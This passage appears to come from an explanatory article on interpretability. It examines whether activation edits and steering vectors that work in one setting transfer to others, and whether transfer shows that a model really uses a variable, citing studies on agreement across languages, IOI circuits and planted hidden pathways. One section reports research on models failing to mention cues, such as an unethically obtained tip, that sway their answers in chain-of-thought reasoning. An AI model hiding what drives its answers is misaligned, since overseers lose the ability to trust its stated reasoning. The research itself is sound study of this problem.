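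The subject's number has less influence on the verb in the second set, although the later layers use the state as before. The researcher can predict this just by reading the states on the new prompts. But the prediction fails if some unmeasured feature of the text affects both the state and the verb, for example by also changing what later layers read from other positions.

### What the word usually means

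Interpretability researchers rarely draw such diagrams. When they write that an edit transports or transfers, they usually mean that they tested it in another setting and it worked. The formula, by contrast, is used to predict the effect in a setting where nobody has run the experiment.

Measuring an edit's effect in a new setting is often better than predicting it, since a researcher with access to a model's weights can repeat the edit on almost any text without assuming anything about what the old and new settings share. But the result covers only the settings tried, so a prediction is more useful for prompts that don't exist yet, such as those users will write after a model's release.

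Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to specify what their evidence establishes before they extend it. They ask for three things:

- The estimand is the exact quantity the researcher wants to know, such as the average change in the logit difference when a singular state replaces a plural one at "cabinet".
- The intervention class is the set of manipulations that would measure it. Overwriting with natural states and adding a steering vector belong to different classes.
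- The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. After the single overwrite at the start of this subject, it contained mediation, damage, a hidden pathway and copied context.

By this standard, a steering vector that makes a model more polite is only a way to control the model until someone shows that the vector corresponds to a variable the model uses.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. This figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may not intend causally.

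They also argue that failures of model editing, such as an edited fact that reverts when someone rephrases the question, are predictable results of unexamined assumptions about transport. However, they list as an open question whether the formal criteria can predict, before an edit, which prompts it will affect. The theory is a plausible explanation of these failures, but they don't show that it would have predicted them.

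### Why a successful transfer does not prove mediation

Joshi and colleagues suggest that a steering vector's transfer to other kinds of text is one kind of evidence that the model really uses a given variable. Transfer makes some other explanations less likely, but damage and hidden pathways can transfer too.

If a damaged model falls back on "is", and the researcher counts every change from "are" to "is" as a success, the edit will appear to succeed on news articles, recipes and novels. It may also appear to succeed in other models that have the same fallback. Testing in more settings repeats the mistake unless each test includes a control.

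A hidden pathway can also be available in every setting, because new prompts don't change a model's weights. The pathways Liu and Chen planted are present for every text. In unmodified GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues' name-position direction acts mostly through a dormant pathway, yet it still lowered the logit difference on new names and sentences.

Testing independently trained models doesn't fully rule out hidden pathways. A particular direction is unlikely to activate the same hidden pathway in two unrelated models, but a researcher who repeats the whole search in each model may find a different hidden pathway every time.

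*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim. Writing working states into models that had lost a behaviour restored it in 19 of 30 cases. The paper concludes only that the intervention can restore the behaviour, since the behaviour may have been lost in another way.

### Why a failed transfer does not refute mediation

A direction can mediate the effect of the subject's number in one model and do nothing in another because the second model stores the same information in rotated coordinates. Even in the same model, an edit can fail on a new set of prompts because most of them are of a type on which it never worked, like the long phrases above.

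The receiving setting may also lack the computation that the edit is supposed to influence. Spanish verbs change with the subject ("hablo", "hablas", "habla"), but the Swedish verb "talar" stays the same for every person. An edit that switches the model's representation of the subject from first to third person could therefore change the verb in a Spanish sentence but leave the output unchanged in Swedish, even if it changes the representation as intended in both.

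Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared such languages in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They prompted six models to conjugate verbs, and overwrote the output of one attention head at a time to measure its effect on the verb form. They then correlated the resulting maps of important heads between languages within each model. Their final set of 29 languages contains 24 in which the tested verbs change with the subject, four in which they don't, and English, where only the third person singular differs.

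The maps for two languages with changing verbs were much more similar to each other than to the map for a language without them. The English map was closer to those of the first group in exactly the cases where the English verb changes. The important heads also seem to do different things in the two groups. They directed about 29% of their attention to the pronoun in languages with changing verbs, compared with 18% in the others.

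This fits the idea that a model shares machinery between languages when they require the same operation. But part of the difference may come from the measure. To include Swedish, Gidi and colleagues had to measure the change in the score of a single word form, because Swedish has no rival form to compare it with. If changing the pronoun hardly affects the score of "talar", the Swedish map will contain mostly small, noisy effects, and noisy maps correlate poorly even when the heads are the same. They also didn't move any states between languages, so the study shows where an edit would have something to act on, but not whether it would work.

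Models can also solve the same task in different ways. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looks for the attention heads that matter most for indirect object identification (IOI). In GPT-2 Small, these are the name movers, which copy the right name. In Pythia 1B, they are heads that attend to the previous token, and in OLMo 1B, heads that signal which name to avoid. Yet the 1B models in the study rank the right name above the wrong one almost 100% of the time. The paper recommends reusing the search procedure on a new model but deriving the circuit from scratch.

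The differences may be smaller than this ranking suggests, because the ranking relies on ablation. If backup heads replace ablated name movers more fully in Pythia than in GPT-2, the name movers will look unimportant in Pythia even if the model normally uses them. Whether or not this happens, a failed test in Pythia is weak evidence about what the name movers do in GPT-2.

An unsuccessful search in the new setting rules out only the interventions that the researchers tried, as *When Skills Fail to Compose* points out. It doesn't show that the mechanism is spread across the whole model.

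### What a controlled success supports

If an edit has a larger effect than its matched control in both settings, the effect isn't peculiar to the original prompts or caused by any disturbance that the control reproduces. Later computation in both settings responds similarly to something specific in the edit. To conclude that the model normally uses it, a researcher still needs evidence about how the model produces its output without the edit.

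Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. In both languages, overwriting the output of one attention head in layer 13 strongly affected the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The head's output varies most along a direction that separates singular from plural subjects.

They also found a neuron in the same layer's feed-forward network that responds to this signal. Positive values promote words such as "are" and "were", while negative values promote "is", "was" and "has". The separation is imperfect, since negative values also promote a few plural verbs from other languages, including Spanish "continúan".

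Ferrando and Costa-jussà then added the direction from the English examples to the head's output on Spanish sentences. With singular subjects, this switched the model's average preference to the plural verb. Subtracting the direction with plural subjects switched the preference to the singular verb. Apart from the verbs, the most probable next words stayed mostly the same.

Damage that favours one verb form can't explain opposite changes from opposite edits, and severe general damage would have altered the other words. A hidden pathway is harder to exclude, because the researchers chose the steering strength for its effect, and steering at that strength may have pushed the head's output beyond its natural range. But the overwrites used natural outputs of the same head and also changed the verb, and the neuron provides a plausible natural route. Together, these results are fairly good evidence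 that the direction mediates agreement in both languages. Steering with an unrelated direction of equal length would be a useful further control.

The result holds only partly in Gemma 2 2B, a later model. That model has a corresponding head in layer 19, and steering with the model's English direction weakened its preference for the correct Spanish verb. But steering reversed the average preference only for plural subjects. The study tested only Gemma models, so the result may not hold for other developers' models.

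### When the receiving setting decides

Even a successful transfer may reflect the new setting more than the edit. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to make models more open about what influences their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions containing an added cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a tip obtained unethically, that pointed to a wrong option. They then checked whether the model mentioned the cue in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

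Each of their main steering vectors was the average difference between states in responses that mentioned the cue and responses that didn't. They built a vector for each of four cues on one set of science questions (GPQA), and for each of three question sets with the professor cue. They tried every vector in the other settings too.

Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of three models. With the professor cue, steering raised the share of responses that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on general knowledge questions (MMLU), 10 on reasoning tasks (BBH) and 6 on GPQA.

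Nguyen and colleagues compared each transferred vector's effect in the new setting with the effect that setting's own vector had there, and with the effect the transferred vector had in its original setting. The table shows the correlations over all three models.

| Transfer between | With the new setting's own effect | With the vector's effect at its source |
|---|---|---|
| cues | 0.87 | 0.11 |
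| question sets | 0.97 | 0.22 |

How well a vector worked at its source is therefore almost useless for predicting how well it will work elsewhere. Suppose that every vector raises mentions by 5 points in setting A and by 25 points in setting B. A vector from A will then seem to improve when it moves to B, and a vector from B will seem to transfer badly to A, even though the two are equally effective.

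The high correlations are partly inflated because the two effects in the new setting are measured on the same questions and against the same unsteered responses. An unusually low count of mentions without steering would make both effects look larger. Nguyen and colleagues split the questions in half and measured one effect on each half. The correlations fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for question sets. After correcting for the added noise from smaller samples, they found both results consistent with a perfect correlation, though the correction for cues is too imprecise to be very informative.

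The vectors' directions are another reason not to credit any one of them. Four methods of building a vector gave increases of 24 to 28 points on MMLU. But when Nguyen and colleagues compared the vectors for the professor cue on GPQA, those found by optimisation were almost at right angles to those based on average differences, with cosines of at most 0.04. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built from BBH and MMLU had almost no effect on the dataset they came from but a positive effect on GPQA. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that a vector can capture a useful feature even if it has no effect on the dataset used to build it. It could also mean that Qwen's responses on GPQA are easy to push in this direction.

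None of the listed experiments includes a random vector of equal length as a control, but the pattern of changes gives some idea of how specific the effect is. On MMLU, 29% of Gemma-3 12B's responses began to mention the cue and only 3% stopped, so the steering changed responses mostly in one direction. On GPQA, 22% began and 16% stopped, which looks much more like a general disturbance.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the steering layer separately for each setting, so comparing the 26 points on MMLU with the 6 on GPQA doesn't isolate the effect of the question set. A single language model judged all the responses, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. The experiments show that steering can make Gemma-3 12B mention cues more often in several settings, but not that any of the vectors is the state that normally determines whether the model mentions one.

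### Four combinations

Mediation and transfer are therefore separate findings, and all four combinations are possible. In each row of the next table, the evidence for mediation comes from tests other than the transfer. The last example, from Deng and colleagues, is a trained module that had probably memorised its training answers.

| | Works in the new setting | Fails in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
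| **Probably mediates in the original setting** | Ferrando and Costa-jussà's English direction for the subject's number also changes Spanish verbs. | Name movers copy the right name in GPT-2 Small, but *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* finds that Pythia 1B relies mainly on other heads. |
| **Probably does not mediate in the original setting** | Makelov and colleagues' feed-forward direction affects new names and sentences, mostly by a route that is normally inactive. | Deng and colleagues' module gives right answers in training but fails when the test answers are new. |
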